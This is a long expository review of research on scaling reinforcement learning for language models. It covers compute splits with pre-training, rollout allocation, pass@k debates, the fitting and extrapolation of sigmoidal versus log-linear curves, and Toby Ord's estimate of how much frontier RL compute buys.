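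Those percentages are weak evidence about large language models. By Lambert's estimate, RL's share is now usually above half, but the best share in chess was still rising at the end of the range. The predicted pass rate also changes little near the best split, so a developer could miss it by several percentage points with little loss.

A smaller experiment suggests that the pattern carries over to text. Shen and colleagues ran RL from 14 pre-training checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters, taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. A lower loss again predicted a higher pass rate after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The experiment used only one model size, so it could not test the effect of N.

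### Rollouts, problems and updates

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, took the model as given and asked how to divide the sampling. They measured compute as the total number of rollouts:

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × updates

With 32 problems per update, a budget of 1,048,576 rollouts allows 4,096 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, 256 updates at 128, or 64 updates at 512. Using more rollouts per problem makes each update more accurate but leaves fewer updates in which the model can improve.

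The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours, and most used one model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers sorted problems by how often this model solved them before RL. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. They tried 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem, fitted a sigmoidal curve to each setting's results, and took the best curve at every budget, much as Hoffmann and colleagues took the envelope of their loss curves.

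The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off at 512 on the easy set and at a smaller number on the hard set, where 512 gave worse results. Many of the extra rollouts on the hard set went to problems on which every attempt failed, and those rollouts contribute nothing to the update. Smaller groups left more updates for problems the model could already solve some of the time.

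On the easy set, extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems it solved in all four attempts. On the hard set, they mainly raised the share it solved at least once in four attempts.

In theory, a model learning a single problem should benefit more from extra updates than from extra rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the different result with many problems to interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. At equal compute, models trained with 8 rollouts per problem ended up with more problems they almost never solved than models trained with 128. The researchers conclude that using more rollouts per problem spreads the improvement more evenly across problems.

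The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of rollouts per problem. On the easy set, the final score varied by 1.9% across the problem counts tested and by 9.2% across the rollout counts. On the hard set, it varied by 2.2% and 3.1%, respectively. They recommend choosing the number of rollouts to suit the budget, using the fewest problems per update that keep training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into updates.

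Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because the number of rollouts at which gains level off depends on the model and the problems. With only 500 training problems, that number fell to 256, and 512 rollouts led to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues found that the split between problems and attempts hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem.

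### Where the studies agree

| Study | What varied | Models | Performance measure | Compute measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Model size, RL compute, number of problems | 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters | Failure rate on mathematics problems | 6 FLOP per parameter per rollout token |
| Shen and colleagues | Model size, pre-training tokens, RL compute | 20 million to 680 million parameters | Pass rate on chess puzzles | 10 FLOP per parameter per rollout token, plus pre-training |
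| Cheng, Xie and colleagues | Rollouts per problem, problems per update, updates | 4 billion to 8 billion parameters | Average pass rate over four attempts at mathematics problems | Number of rollouts |

In the studies by Tan and by Shen, models that were stronger at the start of RL gained more from the same RL compute. Tan's group attributes this to model size, while Shen's group found a stronger effect from the number of pre-training tokens. These explanations may overlap, since Qwen's larger models probably had a lower pre-training loss, which Tan's group did not measure. Tan's group also tried 4 to 32 rollouts per problem in a side experiment on models with 7 billion parameters, and the best number rose with the compute budget.

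The slopes are not comparable, partly because the laws take different forms. Under Tan's law, ten times the compute cuts a 72-billion-parameter model's failure rate from 50% to 38%, a gain of 12 points, or from 10% to 7.7%, a gain of 2.3 points. Under Shen's law, the gain in points is the same in both cases. The studies also measure compute differently. Counting rollouts, for example, leaves out model size, although a rollout of the same length takes 144 times as much compute on a 72-billion-parameter model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

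### Does the base model limit what RL can reach?

In the chess experiments, RL raised the pass rate substantially, but the share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat and sometimes fell. Extra pre-training often raised that share more than RL did with the same compute. These results are relevant to the dispute over whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

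The usual evidence is Pass@N, also written pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts (N here is not the number of parameters). Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, a model has a 5% chance of solving each one. After RL, it has an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

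| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, before RL | Solved at least once, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

RL has made this model far more useful to someone who takes a single answer, but less useful to someone who can check a hundred answers and keep a correct one. Pass@100 cannot show whether the model has lost an ability or seldom uses it. If RL had left a 0.1% chance of solving each of the four problems per attempt, instead of none, Pass@100 would be 64%, but 5,000 attempts per problem would solve nearly all ten.

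In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. This held on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In their own RL run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

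Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so they read its reasoning on the school mathematics problems it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its score regardless of the number of attempts.

Even if the base model sets a limit, their RL runs were far below it, so something else limited them. With six RL algorithms, Pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's Pass@256.

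ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, seemed to show the opposite. As *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes the result, prolonged RL on several kinds of task gave lasting gains in Pass@N. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model with many more attempts:

| Test | Attempts | Base model | ProRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
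| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Longer training greatly improved the first attempt, but the base model still caught up on the last two tests. The AIME gap is only three of the competition's 30 problems. *The Invisible Leash* also reports that RL widened the range of solvable problems on selected tasks.

Prompts can make RL appear to widen the range of problems a model solves. *Steepest Paths First* found this effect in a short RL run when the base model's prompt suppressed step-by-step reasoning. With matched prompts that allowed reasoning, RL raised Pass@1 by 7.2 points but changed Pass@256 on the harder problems by no more than 0.4 points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved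 all 29 within 64 attempts.

The clearest counterexamples come from tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that reads images on maze navigation. The base model solved none of the more complex mazes in 512 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34.0% to 51.0% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved.

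An overall Pass@N can also combine gains on some problems with losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Updates on problems that the model already solved tended to do the most damage. The chess models showed a similar mixture. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

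Yue and colleagues are therefore right about most published RL on mathematics, where the gains come mainly from finding known solutions more often. Their stronger claim, that the base model limits what RL can achieve, does not hold for every task. Large-N pass rates are also weak evidence for such a claim, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats them as only a proxy for what a base model can do. Longer training may matter too, since *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. However, the retest of ProRL suggests that the widening is not reliable.

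### A joint law for both stages

Shen and colleagues fitted a joint law over model size, pre-training compute and RL compute, but only for small chess models. Neither they nor Tan's group varied all three for language models. Shen's group varied pre-training at one size, 1 billion parameters, and Tan's group varied size among models that had already finished pre-training.

To fit such a law, researchers would need to vary model size and pre-training tokens independently. Released model families are a poor substitute because their developers chose the training text for each size. Each RL run would also have to be long enough to start flattening, since Shen's log-linear law has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of their larger models would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. Language models would need much more compute. The longest run to which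 Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve took 50,000 GPU-hours, and thirty-six runs of that length would take 1.8 million, more than four times the GPU-hours used in their whole study.

The number of rollouts per puzzle would also have to change with the budget. Shen and colleagues always used 8, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that groups this small are best only at small budgets. If the same holds for chess, the law understates what RL can do at large budgets, and the best share for RL is higher than 20% to 28%.

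The test problems must also suit every model in the study. Shen and colleagues left the easiest puzzles out of their fit because the stronger models already solved nearly all of them, which made those models' gains look small.

Finally, the law has to predict results for models larger than those used to fit it, and the chess law was weakest at this. When Shen and colleagues left out all runs of one model size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest.

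## How are saturating curves fitted, and how far can they be extrapolated?

Researchers fit a saturating curve to a run's pass rates, extend it to more compute, and check the forecast by training for longer. In RL for language models, the longest check reached just under three times the compute used for the fit. Several curve shapes pass checks of that length, even though their forecasts for ten times the compute can differ by tens of percentage points.

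### Fitting the ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues had three constants to find for each run: the ceiling A, the midpoint C_mid and the steepness B. Adjusting all three at once proved difficult, so they worked in steps:

1. They discarded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
2. They listed 71 possible ceilings, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced midpoints from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours.
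3. For each of the 7,100 pairs, a standard routine found the steepness that brought the curve closest to the measured pass rates.
4. They kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

With the ceiling and midpoint fixed, the routine adjusts only one constant, so it is less likely to stop at a poor solution than the Chinchilla program, which adjusted five. Khatri and colleagues got identical results from different starting values. Because of the grid's range, no fitted ceiling can exceed 80%. This did not affect their runs, whose ceilings were all below 72%, but a stronger model would need a wider grid.

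The 0.02 margin of error from the three repeat runs measures how much the ceiling varies with randomness in training. It excludes the error from choosing the wrong curve shape, which can be much larger.

### Power law or sigmoid

Pre-training studies usually fit a power law. For a pass rate, it takes the form

R(C) = A − K/C^B

where K is a fitted constant and A is again the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tried this form on their 100,000-hour run, using different stretches of the data, and compared it with the sigmoidal curve.

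| GPU-hours used in the fit | Power-law ceiling | Sigmoidal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 0 to 50,000 | – | 0.645 |
| 0 to 100,000 | – | 0.655 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 removes only 7% of the range but lowers the power law's forecast by 26 percentage points. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then a developer has paid for most of the run.

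The early data distort the power-law fit because a power law cannot accelerate on a logarithmic axis. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before, but the real run sped up until its midpoint, at about 10,900 hours, and then slowed down. The closest a power law can come to the acceleration is a nearly straight line, which requires a small exponent and a distant ceiling. Leaving out the early hours removes part of the acceleration, so the forecast becomes more accurate.

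At high compute the two forms agree. Write z for (C_mid/C)^B. The sigmoidal curve has made a share 1/(1 + z) of its total gain, and when z is small this is close to 1 − z. Substituting that into the sigmoidal formula gives

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R0) × C_mid^B/C^B

which is the power law with K equal to (A − R0) × C_mid^B. The table uses the fitted values for this run, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours.

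| GPU-hours | z | Share of gain, sigmoidal | Share of gain, power-law approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.77 | 21% | −277% |
| 10,909 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 25,000 | 0.244 | 80% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 93% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 98% | 98% |

S-shaped curves also appear in pre-training. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits pre-trained models' accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with a sigmoidal function of the logarithm of compute. This is the same formula that Khatri and colleagues use, with the starting level R0 set to 25%, the score from guessing among four answers. The paper fits an ordinary power law to the models' loss, and also to their accuracy after a conversion that stretches the scale without limit as accuracy nears 100%. Part of the difference between the pre-training and RL curves therefore comes from the choice of metric.

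### When a run is too short to show its ceiling

The sigmoidal fit was stable on the 100,000-hour run because the data went far past the midpoint. Before the midpoint, z is large and 1/(1 + z) is close to 1/z, so the gain is approximately

(A − R0) × (C/C_mid)^B

Early in the curve, a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can offset each other. With B = 1.70, doubling the total gain and making the midpoint 1.5 times as late leaves the start of the curve almost unchanged. The table compares two such curves, assuming a starting pass rate of 30%.

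| GPU-hours | Ceiling 64.5%, midpoint 10,909 | Ceiling 99%, midpoint 16,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| 5,000 | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| 10,909 | 47.3% | 53.0% |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 95.9% |

Measuring the pass rate with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems gives a sampling error of up to 0.4 percentage points. This error is large enough to hide the difference at 2,000 hours, even though the final pass rates differ by 32 points.

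Shen and colleagues had this problem with most of their chess models, so they fitted the log-linear law, which is the tangent to the sigmoidal curve at one point.

### The Berkeley comparison

In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fitted both laws to the same runs, then trained for longer to see which one held. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They tested the models from both runs on mathematics (MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME), coding (LiveCodeBench) and planning (ACPBench).

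The curves were fitted to the first 200 updates. Training then continued to update 350, using nearly twice as many GPU-hours in total as the first 200 updates. For the sigmoidal curve, R0 was fixed at the base model's measured score, and the ceiling could take any value up to 100%. A numerical search covered midpoints and steepnesses, and a formula gave the best ceiling for each pair.

The two curves were hard to tell apart within the fitted range, which ends at roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in the average score on the five tests. The next table applies the published constants to the mixed run's scores on the 2024 AIME.

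| GPU-hours | Sigmoidal | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| 2,000 | 40.1% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| 8,000 | 45.7% | 51.5% |
| 40,000 | 46.5% | 66.9% |

The two laws differ by at most two points over the fitted range, by six at twice the compute, and by 20 at ten times the compute.

In the continued training, the mathematics-only run followed the log-linear law more closely than the sigmoidal curve. The mixed run flattened, and the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing amount. The sigmoidal curve was closer to the mixed run's scores on MATH500, the AIME, ACPBench and the five-test average. Both laws gave dependable forecasts on the mathematics tests but less reliable ones on coding and planning, where scores moved erratically. The five-test average was smoother than the individual test scores, so a good forecast of the average is weak evidence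 that any one test can be forecast well.

Nearly doubling the compute may just have moved the mixed run further along its curve, so these results don't show that one run has a ceiling and the other has none.

The fitted ceilings were also unreliable. For the mathematics-only run, the best fit on MATH500 had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the search allowed, and a midpoint near the end of the fitted data. The same run's fit on LiveCodeBench also had a ceiling of 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the model's score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%. For the mixed run, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in updates. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

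Evidence from a related setting supports the S-shape over a longer span. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks AI agents that work on a task for hours and learn from the results of their actions. Over 12 hours and 134 tasks, a sigmoidal curve in the logarithm of time fitted the average scores better than three other S-shaped curves and much better than a log-linear one. Curves fitted to the early part of the work also predicted the rest. These curves plot scores against the agent's working time rather than RL training compute, so they support the S-shape as a description of learning from feedback but do not show where an RL run will flatten.

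### Why both shapes fit a short stretch

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the agreement with a simplified theory of RL. They treat answering as choosing a strategy and then executing it, and assume that RL mainly changes which strategies the model chooses.

One test of whether RL changes the choice of method used a language model to sort answers to 240 questions by method, with 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-only RL model. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the RL model. On one coding question, the base model used three methods across its 16 answers, and the RL model used binary search every time. About 13% of the RL model's answers used a method that none of the base model's answers to the same question used. Those methods may have been rare before RL rather than absent, since 16 samples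 can easily miss a rare method.

In the theory, let u be the probability that the model picks a strategy that works. An update strengthens a strategy in proportion to two things, how often the model tries it and how far its score exceeds the average. Working strategies come up with probability u and beat the average score by 1 − u, so the logarithm of their odds rises at a rate proportional to u(1 − u). Converting odds back into a probability brings in the same factor again:

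du/dC = k × [u(1 − u)]²

where k is a constant. Learning is slow when u is near 0, because the model rarely succeeds and has little to reinforce. It is slow again when u is near 1, because nearly every attempt succeeds and there are few failures to compare with. Solving the equation for a model that starts at u = 10% gives the compute needed to reach each level, with the compute needed to reach 50% as the unit.

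| Probability of a working strategy | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.27 |
| 90% | 2.00 |
| 99% | 9.14 |

The result is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, though not exactly the one that Khatri and colleagues fit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that either law can approximate it while u moves from a to b, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (b − a)². The log-linear law can do so because it is a straight line on this axis, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

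They describe the error as below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points, but their appendix gives larger error bounds for some of these stretches. For a rise from 65% to 95%, the error could be as much as 4.9 points for the sigmoidal law and 1.75 points for the log-linear one, so the log-linear law can have the tighter bound even late in training.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that there is a single training problem and that the model has stopped improving at executing strategies. Under these assumptions u can never exceed 1, so the straight line must fail eventually. The theory doesn't predict when that will happen in a real run, where the model may still be learning to execute its strategies or meeting new kinds of problem.

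### A tenfold forecast, worked through

The tangent shows how large the disagreement becomes. Shen and colleagues derive the slope of the sigmoidal curve at any point. If f is the share of the total gain that the model has already made, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is

B × ln(10) × f × (1 − f)

as a share of the total gain. At the midpoint f is one half, and with B = 1.70 the slope is 1.70 × 2.303 × 0.25 = 0.98. A straight line from the midpoint therefore adds 98% of the total gain over the next tenfold increase. Added to the 50% already made, this gives 148% of everything the model could ever gain under the sigmoidal curve. The curve itself reaches 1/(1 + 10^(−1.70)), or 98%.

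For a model that starts at a 30% pass rate and has a ceiling of 64.5%, the line predicts 81% and the saturating curve predicts 64%. A pass rate of 81% does not look impossible, so a forecaster who had only the line would have no reason to distrust the prediction.

The line can also predict too little, as the same calculation from other starting points shows.

| Share of gain made at the point of the fit | Straight line after ten times the compute | Sigmoidal curve after ten times the compute |
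|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 85% |
| 50% | 148% | 98% |
| 90% | 125% | 99.8% |

A log-linear slope is therefore a poor guide to the next tenfold increase unless the forecaster knows how far along the curve the run is. That position depends on the curve's ceiling, which cannot be determined from short runs.

The line and the curve differ little after one doubling of compute from the midpoint. The line predicts 79% of the total gain and the curve 76%, a difference of about one percentage point in this example's pass rate. The line passes 100% of the total gain at a little over three times the midpoint compute.

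The power law that Tan and colleagues fitted to the failure rate gives a third kind of forecast, in which the pass rate approaches 100% very slowly. For their 72-billion-parameter model, the fitted slope means that halving the failure rate takes more than 400 times the compute. The law explains more than 99% of the variation in their runs.

### What a fitted curve leaves out

A fitted curve extends one run under unchanged conditions. Several things that matter to a forecaster are outside it.

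For Cheng, Huang and colleagues' mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on the 2024 AIME was 36%. With 5,000 coding problems added to the training set, the same base model reached 46% after 200 updates. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's written solutions took it to 63%, in a test that let the model reason at length. The 36% ceiling was a fair estimate of where the mathematics-only run was heading, but it was well below what the model could learn with different training.

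Gains on problems like those used in training may not carry over to other tasks, and a curve of those gains does not show losses elsewhere. In the Berkeley mathematics-only run, the AIME score rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, while scores fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of using software tools and from 66.2% to 59.6% on following instructions.

The slope formula includes the factor f × (1 − f), which at 95% of the gain is about a fifth of its value at the midpoint. If the ceiling is close to 100%, that slowdown may only mean that few unsolved problems remain on the test, as with the easiest puzzles in the chess study. Tan and colleagues point out that scores on different mathematics tests improve at different rates, so the fitted constants in all such laws depend on the choice of test and have no general meaning.

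A smooth curve cannot predict that a run will break down. Khatri and colleagues advise watching the share of attempts that hit the length limit. With 768 attempts per update, a share of 10% to 15% usually destabilised training, and the pass rate did not recover without intervention. With the final recipe, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2% on the larger Scout model.

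Unstable runs are difficult to compare fairly with stable ones. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits sigmoidal curves to most of its runs after removing outlying measurements. For runs that do not follow the curve, it takes the highest score before any collapse as the ceiling. This tends to favour the stable runs, because a fitted ceiling is a prediction for unlimited compute, whereas the highest observed score is one the run has already achieved. Removing outliers also makes training look smoother than it was.

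### The longest forecasts tested

A forecast is supported only up to the largest extrapolation anyone has tested. These are the extrapolation tests in the RL studies of language models.

| Study | Curve | Used for the fit | Checked against | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, recipe variants and repeat runs | Sigmoidal | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
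| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, large batch | Sigmoidal | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | Sigmoidal | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Sigmoidal and log-linear | 200 updates | 350 updates | Almost 2 times |
| *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* | Sigmoidal | First 71% of measurements, on average | Remaining 29% | About 1.4 times, if evenly spaced |
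| Tan and colleagues | Power law in failure rate | Models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 times in model size |
| Shen and colleagues | Log-linear | All runs but those left out | The runs left out | Within the range of the other runs, except for the smallest and largest models |

Tan and colleagues also predicted the later part of each run from its early steps. Shen and colleagues extrapolated beyond their data to calculate the best split of compute between pre-training and RL. Their calculation covers models with up to 2 billion parameters and total budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP, but the largest model in their RL runs had 680 million parameters. The calculated best scores closely match the measured ones where both exist, but nobody has checked the rest.

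Researchers have tested much longer extrapolations elsewhere, by factors of about 190 for Chinchilla and 100 for the Elo scaling laws in games. Those results don't transfer to RL for language models, where the curve starts from a pre-trained model and the performance metric has a fixed maximum.

Researchers could test a tenfold extrapolation with a run less than half as long as the longest in Khatri and colleagues' study. They could fit curves to the first 4,000 GPU-hours, which is past the midpoint of about 2,500 in the study's standard recipe, and compare the forecasts with the results of a 40,000-hour run. By then, the sigmoidal and log-linear forecasts would differ enough for a single run to show which is more accurate.

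## How much does more reinforcement learning buy in frontier models?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, publish almost none of the kinds of measurements used to draw the curves in the previous sections. The best-known outside estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded in October 2025 that about a million times more RL compute would improve a model as much as one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord based his estimate on a few graphs and a conversion rate taken from elsewhere, and plausible changes to these inputs lower the figure to tens of thousands or less. Frontier models have since improved faster than Ord's forecast suggested, but developers changed several things at once, so RL compute can't account for all of the improvement.

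### Ord's estimate

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots the score against the RL compute used in training, and the other plots it against inference compute, the compute the model uses to reason before answering. Both have logarithmic axes. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared their slopes and reasoned as follows:

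1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which is roughly half.
2. At half the slope, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. In general, multiplying inference compute by k matches multiplying RL compute by k².
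3. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Ord estimates that this is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, citing Jones's Hex experiments and Epoch AI's survey of such trade-offs.
4. Since 1,000² is 1,000,000, one GPT generation is worth about a million times more RL compute.

Ord checked the second step in two ways. A graph from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's charts also show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much RL compute as o1, and the rule predicts that this would cut the tokens needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

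### Testing the steps

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original o1 graphs, so Ord had to infer that each axis covered a factor of 100. In a November 2025 revision, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reproduced a copy of the graphs with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor. The absolute amounts are still secret.

The o3 graph doesn't show which kind of training compute it plots. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) argues that it must be RL compute alone. The first version of o1 on the graph had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pre-training.

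The slopes are less certain than the axes because they come from a handful of points on one competition and from one company's models. A straight line on such a graph is also only the middle of an S-shaped curve. Ord compared o3 with GPT-5 too and found another threefold saving in tokens, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute. Ord assumed a tenfold increase because the rule predicts one, so this comparison does not test the rule.

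The RL graph may also combine the effects of more training and longer answers. In the discussion under a forum copy of *How well does RL scale?*, Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during RL. If o1's answers grew too, part of its 33-point gain came from longer reasoning, and RL adds even less at a fixed answer length than Ord's figures imply.

The exchange rate between training and test-time compute in the third step is the weakest part of the argument. Jones found that in Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute was equivalent to 15 times more test-time compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to only 15², or 225, times more test-time compute, well short of 1,000. Hex agents also use test-time compute to search through moves, whereas o1 uses it to write out reasoning.

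Errors in either input grow quickly because the slope ratio is an exponent. The table gives the RL increase needed to match 100 times more pre-training compute.

| Inference increase worth 100 times more pre-training | RL slope half of inference's (Ord) | RL slope 55% of inference's (o1 graphs, unrounded) | Equal slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (Ord) | 1,000,000 | 285,000 | 1,000 |
| 225 times (Hex) | 51,000 | 19,000 | 225 |

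Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information RL provides per token. A commenter on the forum copy objected that a constant disadvantage would shift the RL curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, which falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed and suggested that answers getting longer during training could be part of the cause. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows roughly as the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only about ten times as many steps.

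That would halve RL's slope. The commenter pointed out that developers could avoid some of the loss by controlling answer length, and expected them to invest more in training problems as RL compute became expensive. The commenter guessed that, for an equal gain, RL compute has to grow as pre-training compute to the power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. On the commenter's guess, matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. This estimate and the exchange rate from Hex are both guesses, but this one is better reasoned.

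### Longer answers and better answers

Ord's argument also depends on an earlier finding that RL helps models mostly by letting them use longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model that was probably its base. Ord drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the base model fell below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from answers up to 30 times as long.

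| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The difference matters because a company pays for RL once but pays for longer answers each time someone uses the model. The split comes from one pair of models from the early days of reasoning models, when RL runs were small, and it is valid only if Ord identified the right base model.

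Users may still have needed RL to get the larger gain. One critic in the forum discussion asked whether xAI could match its reasoning model Grok 4 by running the purely pre-trained version for 100 times longer. Ord agreed that RL is what makes long reasoning productive, and said that his main claim was about who pays and when. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, discussed below, argues that a model can't do some tasks without more RL, however much inference compute it uses.

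### The price of ten times more RL

Companies could scale RL quickly at first because it was such a small part of training. If RL compute is r times pre-training compute, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r)/(1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
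| 3.75% | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 300% | 4.00 | 31.00 | 7.8 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, in which a 9% increase in training compute produced a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Ord estimates that by October 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

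A million-fold increase from that point would multiply total compute by about 500,000. Ord rounds this up to a million and applies it to Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. The increase would require replacing every chip with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

The conclusion is less stark if the commenter's exponents are right. If RL starts with half of training compute, scaling it up 1,000 to 10,000 times multiplies the total by about 500 to 5,000. Training compute for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so a developer would need between four and a half and six years at that rate, compared with nine and a half for Ord's figure. Even four and a half years of such growth may be hard to sustain, since the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell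 and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

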